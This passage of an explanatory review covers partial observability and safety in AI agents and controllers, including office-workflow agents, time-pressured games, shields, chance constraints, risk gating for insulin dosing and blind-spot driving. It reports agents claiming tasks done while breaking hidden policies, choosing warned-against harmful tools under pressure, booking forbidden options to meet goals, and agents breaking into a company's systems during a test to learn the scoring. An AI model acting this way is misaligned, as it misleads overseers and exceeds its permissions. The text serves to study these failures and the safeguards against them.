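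## Do language-model agents take the same shortcuts?

In a language-model agent, a model such as GPT or Claude chooses the actions and other software carries them out. To change a staff record, for instance, the model calls a *tool*, a small program that sends a request to a database and returns a short reply. The reply usually shows whether the request went through but omits most of the effects. Changing one record can alter others linked to it and trigger automatic rules elsewhere in the system that the agent has no information about. The state is the whole database, but the agent observes only the reply, so it faces partial observability just as a self-driving car does.

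### Two devices and a clearance level

Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *World of Workflows*, told here with invented clearance levels. A company's software has two automatic rules. One lowers an employee's security clearance by a level whenever being assigned another device leaves them with more than three. The other takes away any device that needs a higher clearance than its holder has. The agent doesn't know about either rule, but it knows the company's written policy, which forbids giving anyone a device that needs a higher clearance than theirs.

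The agent has to assign devices D and E, which both need level 3. The employee has level 3 and already holds A, B and C, which need only level 1.

| Agent's step | Tool's reply | Real clearance afterwards | Devices really held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the employee | Level 3 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Assign D | Success | 2 | A, B, C |
| Assign E | Success | 1 | A, B, C |

Assigning D gives the employee a fourth device, so the clearance drops to 2 and the software takes D away. The agent then assigns E to the employee, who no longer has the clearance for it, which breaks the policy. The automatic rules run again, and the employee ends up with neither device and a clearance of 1. The agent has received three good replies and reports that the job is done.

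The word "success" is a proxy cue here, because it shows only that the database accepted the request. Looking up the employee again before assigning E would have revealed the problem in one more step, provided the tool returns the clearance level.

### How often agents break rules they cannot check

Gupta and colleagues built their test on ServiceNow, a business software platform, with more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 longer workflows. The 50 tasks, made from ten templates, took 13 actions on average. A task counted as a safe success only if the agent finished it without breaking a policy. Each model worked under two conditions. In one it saw only the tools' replies, and in the other it also saw an audit log listing the changes each action made to the database.

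| Model | Completed, replies only | Safely completed, replies only | Completed, with log | Safely completed, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When GPT-5.1 saw only replies, it completed 11 tasks and broke a policy in 10 of them. Across the four models, 69% to 91% of completed tasks involved a violation. With the log, the range fell to 48% to 62%, so missing information caused some of the violations but not all. Gupta and colleagues found that the models lost track of records that changed several times and failed to follow chains in which one change set off another.

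In a simpler test, the models did not choose the actions themselves. They read a finished sequence of actions and had to name the broken policy and the action that broke it. They were right 4% to 6% of the time from the replies alone, and 24% to 42% of the time with the log. Sequences that broke several policies were harder, perhaps because they averaged 109,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the log included. In one log shown in the paper, a single update made 88 changes across four tables.

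These rates don't show how often agents break policies in ordinary office work. Experts designed the tasks as traps, and the agents had to follow a set order of steps even where a direct route would have reached the same result. Some tasks had no solution within the policies. The agents had instructions to report such cases, but none of the models identified them correctly.

### Working out the hidden rules

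*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on the same 50 tasks. Each model ran inside a *harness*, software that controls what the model reads and which of its actions are carried out. The harness keeps a record of the current state, checks every proposed action against the written policies, and has a list of hidden rules that starts empty.

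A second program fills the list by searching past runs for changes that no visible action explains and proposing a rule that would account for them. It then tests the rule in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, its first rule was that the software raised the recorded cost of items costing more than $10,000. Tests with cheaper items showed that the software changed their recorded cost too, when somebody created the record.

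The table gives the share of 20 test tasks that each agent completed safely.

| Model | No harness | State record and policy checks | Hidden rules and other lessons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Policy checks alone made the agents safer but often less useful. GPT-5.6-Terra went from violations in a quarter of its tasks to none, but its completion rate fell from 55% to 35%. The last column includes other improvements that the harness made after studying past runs, so Gao and colleagues also removed one part at a time from the finished version for GLM-5.3-Flash. Safe completion fell from 75% to 40% without the list of hidden rules, to 65% without the state record, and to 70% without the policy checks. The large drop without the list is good evidence that many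 of the failures happened because the agents didn't know the hidden rules.

The result is weaker evidence that the method would work in an unfamiliar company. The test tasks were new variants of the ten types used to train the harness, governed by the same automatic rules. During learning, the harness also had access to parts of the database that tool replies leave out. A rival method that stores more general lessons from past runs came within one to three tasks of the new method on every model.

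### Ignorance or a learned habit?

Partial observability is directly relevant here, since both teams define their tasks as POMDPs and supplying the missing facts improved the results. There is much less evidence that the models had learned a shortcut, as the driving clones and maze agents did. Researchers could watch the habit form during training in those earlier experiments, whereas the teams here tested finished models and did not trace the errors back to what the models had learned.

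The agents may not have known that a workflow could undo their work. Similarly, an agent in the gridworld tests of language models could cross a forbidden tile without knowing about the penalty. But a model can check whether a change has lasted without ever seeing a company's rules, and the workflow agents seem to have done little checking. They took 11 to 13 steps on average, fewer than the reference solutions, and rarely tried to undo a violation. A habit of trusting the replies they received would explain this, but so would a prompt that asked them to follow a list of steps closely.

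### When the game does not wait

ServiceNow did not set the agents a deadline. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of time pressure with simple video games that keep moving while the model reasons. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used three in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food and cooking with a partner. They measured time in tokens produced by the model. The game moved on after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and if the model had not chosen an action by then, the game applied a default such as going straight on.

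DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest speed and 0.05 at the fastest. DeepSeek V3, which answers quickly, did equally well at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. At one point in the snake game, V3 moved toward the nearest food and was trapped three moves later. R1 identified the same food as a trap, but the snake had moved by the time R1 finished reasoning, and its plan steered the snake into a wall. A combined system did better. R1 reasoned continuously while V3 acted on the latest view and R1's reasoning so far, and the system's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the speed increased.

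*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* counts the two kinds of failure separately. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways and tested it on a version of Frogger it had not practised, in which a frog has to cross a road and come back. A car could hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, or the model could make a bad move. The table gives the percentage of games that ended each way.

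| Training | Tokens between updates | Hit while reasoning | Bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 400 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| Game waits for the model | 50 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning cut off at every update | 400 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 |
| Reasoning cut off at every update | 50 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| New views during reasoning, rising speed | 400 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 94.6 |
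| New views during reasoning, rising speed | 50 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

The model receives the whole board, so no information stays hidden for long. When training shortened its reasoning, the model made bad moves because it decided too quickly. The model trained in a game that paused while it reasoned never made a bad move, but at the highest speed it lost every game before it could finish reasoning.

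Out-of-date information mattered too, especially at moderate speeds. In a snake game with 200 tokens between updates, showing the model new views while it reasoned raised its score from 0.56 to 0.94. With 50 tokens, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, and training on gradually faster games then raised it to 0.85. The experiment tested one small model on two flat-grid games, so its setting is closer to that of the planners that ran out of computing time than to office work.

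### Deadlines in words

Tests with more realistic tasks usually create time pressure by telling the agent about a deadline. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one for the same job. They told agents that both would achieve the goal, but warned them against the harmful one and described the damage it would do. The safe tool then kept returning errors while messages pressured the agent with, for example, a time limit, a shortage of resources or a threat to its survival.

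Sehwag and colleagues report that all six kinds of pressure increased harmful choices. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. Missing information can't explain this, because the agent had read the warning. Haste may not be the cause either, because the agent could not finish the job with the safe tool no matter how long it worked.

Giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the description and the warning stayed the same. The model seems to have relied partly on the name to judge whether the tool was harmful, which makes the name close to a proxy cue. Unlike in the van example, the fact that mattered was visible to the model.

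*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested milder conditions, in which agents planned trips over more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20, or used tools that occasionally failed. Both changes led the agents to break more of the trip's requirements, particularly explicit ones such as the budget. Pressure may have caused this, but an agent can also lose track of a requirement over 50 steps. In the paper's later scenarios, a rule forbids flying, but only a flight would get the user there on time. The right answer may then be to refuse, and an agent that books the flight has broken a known rule to meet the user's goal.

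Agents also break rules when nobody pressures them. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on simulated financial tasks. The models committed violations in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases where neither the user nor another character asked for one.

The cause of the shortcuts differs from test to test. Haste produced bad moves in the games, missing information produced many of the violations in ServiceNow, and in *PropensityBench* the agents acted against warnings they had read. A single test could measure the effects of haste and missing information together by giving agents the same office task with and without the audit log, and with and without a real time limit.

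### Hidden attackers in cybersecurity research

Researchers can also overlook hidden state when they set up the problem. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 influential papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. The agents in these papers are not language models. Their tasks include detecting intruders and defending networks, where a defender often can't tell which passwords an attacker has stolen.

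Two reviewers, judging each paper separately, found that 20 papers clearly treated a partially observable task as fully observable and another 20 did so to a lesser degree. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledged the problem but left it unsolved. In the remaining 26, the task was not partially observable or the researchers had allowed for what was hidden. McFadden and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may be optimal in simulation but have blind spots in use. An attack that leaves no trace in the agent's observations can do damage undetected.

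They also repaired one such system, an agent that tests websites for a common weakness by building pieces of attack code. Its designers had introduced state aliasing themselves by using a single number for several kinds of web-page element, so different pieces of code could look identical to the agent. Giving each kind its own number raised the share of weaknesses found from 75.2% to 85.3%, averaged over 20 training runs. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (59.4% to 90.9% before, 76.7% to 94.0% after), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

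### Overstepping to find out

An agent can also go wrong by overstepping its permissions to get hidden information. Gupta and colleagues note that audit logs often require special access rights. In their tests, every model completed more of its tasks when it had the log, so an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks would have an incentive to get one without permission. One of the harmful tools in *PropensityBench* forces higher access rights so that the agent can read a log.

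A case outside the laboratory suggests the risk is real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored.

In a POMDP, the value of information takes account of the harm done by looking, such as unauthorised access, only if the reward does.

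Trying out an action to gather information can do harm even when the agent has permission. Gupta and colleagues recommend that agents try out actions to learn how a system responds. In the example of the two devices, an agent that assigned a fourth device to see what happened would lower a real employee's clearance. Gao and colleagues ran such trials in a separate copy of the system, where each check took 13 to 19 actions on average. They also told the agent that carried out the tasks not to switch login details or invent access rights.

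## Which safeguards work when part of the state stays hidden?

The harness that Gao and colleagues built for office agents checks every proposed action against written policies before carrying it out. Because this kind of safeguard is applied to an agent that has already been trained, it can stop a bad action whether the cause was a hurried planner, a copied habit or a wrong reward. MONA, by contrast, changes how the agent is trained and helps only against reward hacks that take several steps. But a safeguard usually has no more information about the world than the agent does, so it also has to allow for hidden facts.

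### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

A *shield* is a component that uses a model of the environment to identify and block actions that could lead to an unsafe state. When part of the state is hidden, the shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

If the plant's owners accept no failures at all, the shield lets the pump without a gauge run only once between services. After a service, the only possible state is "good", so the shield allows a run. The pump may be worn by the end of that run, so the list of possible states becomes "good or worn". Running a worn pump could make it fail, so the shield blocks further runs until the controller has serviced the pump. This schedule prevents all failures but earns less than half as much as the best one.

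In symbols, if B is the list before action a, the list after observation o is

B′ = {s′ : O(o|s′,a) > 0, and T(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in B}

This is the belief update with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible". Building the shield therefore requires knowing that pumps can wear, but not how fast. However, the shield treats a wear rate of one in a million exactly like a rate of one in ten.

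Checking a single step ahead is not enough, because an agent may already be unable to avoid a failure that is several steps away. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, so if it is 20 metres from a broken-down lorry, it can no longer stop in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes in advance which lists of possible states are *winning*, meaning that some policy can avoid every unsafe state forever, whichever state on the list the agent is actually in. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another winning list.

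An agent could satisfy such a rule by never moving. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the agent can still reach its goal with probability 1, so the shield blocks dead ends as well as accidents. The shield can't push the agent towards the goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

### Shields in practice

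The tests used six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took from 2 seconds to just under 3 minutes. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six worlds by agents trained for 5,000 episodes with the learning algorithm REINFORCE. In the last two rows, the researchers began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
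|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so agents without a shield broke the safety rule in about 63% of their training episodes. Agents whose shield was removed gradually had learned most of what it used to enforce. Five violations may be acceptable where an accident is only a nuisance, but removing the shield also removes the guarantee that agents will follow the safety rule.

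Giving an agent the list of possible states without the shield helped it learn, but it could still take risks. In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, one unshielded agent estimated that going south was worth 784 points, 51 more than its next-best option. Going south was a good move from most of the agent's possible positions, but led towards a trap from another. The agent kept going south, hit the trap and lost 1,000 points.

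The shields also worked with actions that reveal hidden state. In Evade, an agent with a short range of vision has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, the shield blocked two of the agent's moves because the robot might have been nearby. The agent then scanned, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

In another of the six worlds, Refuel, the shield could reduce an agent's reward. A rover has to cross a grid on a small battery, with noisy readings of its position and charge, and its movements are partly random. The shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever going on could leave it stranded, so it may need several attempts to get across. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal. An unshielded rover risked running out of charge, but it reached the goal within 13 steps in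 many runs and earned more reward. As episodes got longer, the shielded rover had time for more attempts and the gap in reward closed. A developer who tested only on short episodes would therefore have chosen the unshielded rover, despite its risk of getting stranded.

### When the model leaves something out

A shield's guarantee holds in the real world only if its model is right in certain respects. Carr and colleagues prove that the guarantee can hold even when the model's probabilities are wrong. If the model contains exactly the transitions that are possible, the shield works as intended. If it also contains transitions that never happen, the agent still avoids unsafe states but may no longer be able to reach its goal. If it omits a transition that can happen, the guarantee is void. The proofs also assume that the model of the sensors is correct.

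A model can easily omit a possible transition. Cruise's software in San Francisco, for example, treated a woman as no longer a concern once she had left the car's lane, and a shield built on the same assumption would have let the car accelerate.

Designers can add every transition they can think of to the model, but then the shield blocks more. If the pump model also allowed a good pump to fail without warning, the shield would never let the pump run, and the plant would stop.

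A larger model also takes much longer to process. Even the 37 states of Obstacle can form about 137 billion different lists, although the agent meets only a small fraction of them. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each part. Each part includes the states just across its border, so that its shield also covers moves out of that part. The agent may choose only actions that all the shields allow.

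| World | States | Time for one shield | Time for shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | More than 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that dividing the shield makes shielding possible in worlds two orders of magnitude larger. The largest increase for which it gives sizes is about fivefold, from 9,690 states to 49,235 in Intercept, a task in which the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes. Agents with divided shields had no violations, but they reached their goals in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both groups did so 95% of the time.

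The researchers chose the divisions by hand. Dividing the model does not correct errors in it, and they warn that a shielded agent may still break the safety rule if the real transitions differ from the modelled ones. Even 49,235 states is very few for a street, where the positions and speeds of a few road users give many more combinations.

### What an algorithm can decide

Shields require certainty partly because questions about certainty are easier to answer than questions about probability. The table lists four questions about a known POMDP with finitely many states.

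| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can any policy keep the probability of staying safe forever above, say, 95%? | No, it is undecidable |
| Can any policy do so for a fixed number of steps? | Yes, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially |
| Can any policy avoid all unsafe states and reach the goal with probability 1? | Yes, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of states |
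| Does this particular finite-memory controller keep the probability above 95%? | Yes, in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem |

The question about certainty is decidable because it depends only on which states are possible, not on their exact probabilities. An algorithm can therefore work with a finite number of sets of possible states instead of infinitely many beliefs. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. The shields in the tests took minutes because those worlds were small and far from the worst case.

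For the undecidable question, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy beats the threshold, some controller with finite memory does too. Their proof shows that a run has probability 0 of staying safe forever without reaching a belief from which safety is certain. A controller therefore needs enough memory to follow a good policy for a limited number of steps, until it has probably reached such a belief, and then to stay safe from there. A program that checks finite-memory controllers one by one will eventually find a suitable one if it exists, but may run forever if none does.

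Real systems run for limited periods, so the amount of computation required affects them more than undecidability does. With 4 actions and 10 observations, each step can go 40 ways, and ten steps have about 10 quadrillion possible histories. A car that makes ten decisions a second would reach that number in one second.

### Average harm and the chance of harm

If ruling out all harm is too strict, designers can set a limit on it. They can limit the expected total cost of a run, where c is the cost charged at each step:

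E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Or they can set a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability that any harm happens at all:

P(harm at some step) ≤ δ

These limits can permit different policies. In an example with invented figures, two devices control the blood sugar of people with diabetes overnight, and harm is measured by the number of minutes their blood sugar is too low.

| Controller | Nights with low blood sugar | How long it lasts | Average per night |
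|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| B | 1% | 8 hours | 4.8 minutes |

A meets a limit of 4 minutes of low blood sugar a night on average but exceeds a 5% limit on the chance of any low blood sugar, while B does the reverse. If B's long episodes happened on 0.5% of nights, B would meet both limits, with an average of 2.4 minutes, even though eight hours of low blood sugar could kill somebody. One such night adds as much to the average as 32 short episodes, and the chance of any low blood sugar doesn't depend on how long an episode lasts.

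The two limits agree when an accident costs 1 and ends the run, as long as the designer doesn't discount later costs.

Both limits also average over the hidden state, so a shortcut can satisfy them. If a pedestrian steps out from behind one van in 1,000, a car that never slows down for vans will hit somebody at no more than 0.1% of them, which meets a limit of 0.2% per van. To rule out this shortcut, the designer has to set the limit below the rate of the hazard, or apply it separately to places where the hazard is more common, such as school streets. Both options require an estimate of that rate, which a shield does not need.

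### Gating actions by predicted risk

A recent method tries to do without both a model and a belief. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, train a network to predict how likely each available action is to cause a safety violation soon, given a summary of recent observations and actions. Several other networks, called critics, estimate the long-run reward of each action. If ρ is the predicted risk of action a, and Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the highest and lowest of the critics' estimates, the action's value is

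(1 − ρ) Q⁺(a) + ρ Q⁻(a)

The controller discards every action whose risk is above a threshold and picks the remaining action with the highest value. If none remain, it picks the action with the lowest risk. During training, it also loses some reward for choosing actions with a high predicted risk.

Suppose the critics' estimates of an action's value range from 4 to 10. The combined value is 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.5 at a risk of 0.25. The risk threshold in the glucose tests was 0.25, so the most optimistic critic's estimate always had at least three quarters of the weight for any permitted action. Most of the caution in those tests must therefore come from the threshold and the training penalty.

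Liu and colleagues tested the method on a standard simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses an insulin dose every three minutes. Meals and the delayed effects of insulin are hidden. The table gives the percentage of time that ten virtual adults spent in each glucose range over 14 days. PID is a conventional feedback controller, and Safe-PPO is a reinforcement-learning method designed for safety.

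| Controller | In range (70–180 mg/dL) | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 |
| Planner with a belief | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Risk gating | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Risk gating kept the virtual patients' blood sugar in range the longest, but its lead over PID was small compared with the variation between patients (a standard deviation of at least 12 points for both controllers). Its patients also had low blood sugar for about 14 hours of the two weeks, versus about 6 hours under Safe-PPO. Among virtual adolescents, risk gating again had the most time in range (71.6%), and blood sugar was too low 11.2% of the time.

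The method took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 milliseconds for the planner with a belief. That speed would be a large advantage in a car, but it hardly matters for a device that decides every three minutes.

Liu and colleagues also ran two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that penalise unsafe behaviour. PPO had no safety limit here, while CPO and PCPO train under a limit on the expected penalty.

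| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Circle task: reward | Circle task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.37 | 109.87 | 25.15 | 278.48 |
| CPO | −0.12 | 25.67 | 4.23 | 61.26 |
| PCPO | −0.73 | 5.67 | 3.13 | 51.65 |
| Risk gating | 5.39 | 36.93 | 10.86 | 106.47 |

Risk gating had the most reward per unit of cost in both tasks, and Liu and colleagues emphasise this ratio. The ratio is a poor measure of safety, since PPO ranked second on it in both tasks despite far higher costs. Risk gating exceeded the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25 in both tasks. Of the eight constrained methods in the comparison, only PCPO met the limit, and only in one task, where its reward was negative. A limit on expected cost is a training target that the trained agent may miss.

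The paper's main theoretical result bounds the gap between the method's value estimates and those of an ideal controller that knows the true risk. The paper describes its theory as providing safety guarantees, but this bound does not limit the probability of harm. The theory also assumes that older observations quickly lose their relevance, and that with enough data the predicted risk approaches the true risk given the agent's whole history. These assumptions largely exclude cases in which only older observations reveal a hidden fact. In the glucose tests, the summary covered the last 24 minutes.

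The correlation between predicted and actual risk was 0.998, but Liu and colleagues calculated the actual risk with the same formula as the controller, using the next glucose reading in place of the predicted one. They point out that this is not an independent clinical measure. It also tests predictions over only a few minutes. Insulin lowers blood sugar for hours and the controller can't take back a dose, so doses that each look safe in the short term could be dangerous together.

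### How fast can a car pass a blind spot?

For driving, engineers can apply the idea of a shield to the road. The planner assumes that any area the car can't see might contain a person, who could move at any speed up to a set maximum. When the car sees that part of the area is empty, the planner marks that part as clear. Once that part is out of sight again, the planner gradually marks it as possibly occupied, working inward from the edges at the maximum speed.

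Let d be the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter the car's path, t the car's reaction time and a its braking. At speed v, the car travels vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while braking, so it can stop in time if

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A vehicle with 15 metres of sight distance can stop within that distance at speeds up to 10.7 metres per second (24 mph), assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared. If a wet road halves the braking, the maximum speed falls to 18 mph.

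This rule works for a blind corner that the car can stop short of, but not for the parked van. Somebody could step out from the van's front corner at any moment, and d shrinks to zero as the car reaches that corner, so the car would have to slow to a stop beside every van.

The car can do better by counting the time T that a person needs to cross the gap between the van and the car's path. If the car is less than vT away when the person steps out, its front will have passed before the person gets there. If it is further away than its stopping distance, it can stop. One or the other is always true if the stopping distance is no more than vT, which gives

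v ≤ 2a(T − t)

A child running at 2.5 metres per second crosses a gap of 1.5 metres in 0.6 seconds. With the same reaction time and dry-road braking as before, the car's speed limit is 1.2 metres per second, or less than 3 mph. If the car moves over one more metre, T rises to 1 second and the limit to 13 mph. The rule prevents the car from driving into the child, though the child could still run into its side.

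Assuming that children walk at 1.5 metres per second has the same effect on the limit as the extra metre. A designer can therefore make the driving smoother by changing one number, but the car then relies on a shortcut that fails if a child runs. The guarantee also depends on the car's actual braking and reaction time, and on a correct map of what the car can't see.

### Does caution freeze the robot?

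Safeguards that plan for the worst case can leave an agent with no permitted action. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense crowd, a planner that avoids every place where people might go soon rules out every path forward. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though people walk through the same crowd without trouble. The Munich researchers raised the same objection for cars when they warned about deadlock on streets with many blocked views.

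Better sensing helps when a system is cautious because it can't see well. Palffy and colleagues gained 0.26 seconds by adding radar to a camera. In the formula for the van, that gain would raise the safe speed by 3.1 metres per second, or 7 mph.

Actions that gather information can also greatly reduce the reward lost to strict safety. If the plant again offers a pump inspection that takes one step and deducts 1 point, the shield now allows the controller to inspect the pump after each run and run it again if it is good. A run and an inspection together earn 9 points, and a service follows one time in ten, so the average is 8.5 points over 2.1 steps.

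| Plant | Best average reward per step | Best average with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| No gauge or inspections | 5.18 | 2.50 |
| Inspections | 5.40 | 4.05 |
| Gauge | 8.64 | 8.64 |

Inspections raise the best average reward by only 0.22, but by 1.55 if the plant must have no failures. A designer who judged inspections by average reward alone would greatly underrate them. With a gauge, requiring zero failures does not reduce the best average reward.

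A robot can also avoid freezing by making plans that branch on what it sees later. A fixed path has to avoid every place that each person could reach during the trip. Somebody who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after four seconds, so a single person can block a corridor. A branching plan only has to be safe until the next observation and leave a safe option open whatever the robot then observes. If the robot can stop in 0.7 seconds, it needs to allow for each person moving about 1 metre before it stops. Carr and colleagues' shields work this way, because they separately check each observation that could follow an action. The approach needs a safe fallback, however. Standing still is usually safe for a slow robot in a corridor, but an aircraft can't stop, and a car that stops in traffic may cause a crash.

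Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty about individual people was not the main cause of freezing, because a dense crowd may leave no gap wide enough for a robot even if it perfectly predicts where each person would otherwise walk. People get through crowds by making room for each other, so Trautman and Krause built a planner that predicts how people and the robot will adjust to one another. This lets the robot move, but its safety then depends on whether the people nearby have noticed it and will give way, which is also hidden from the robot. A child behind a van may not have seen the car, so a planner can't count on the child to make room.
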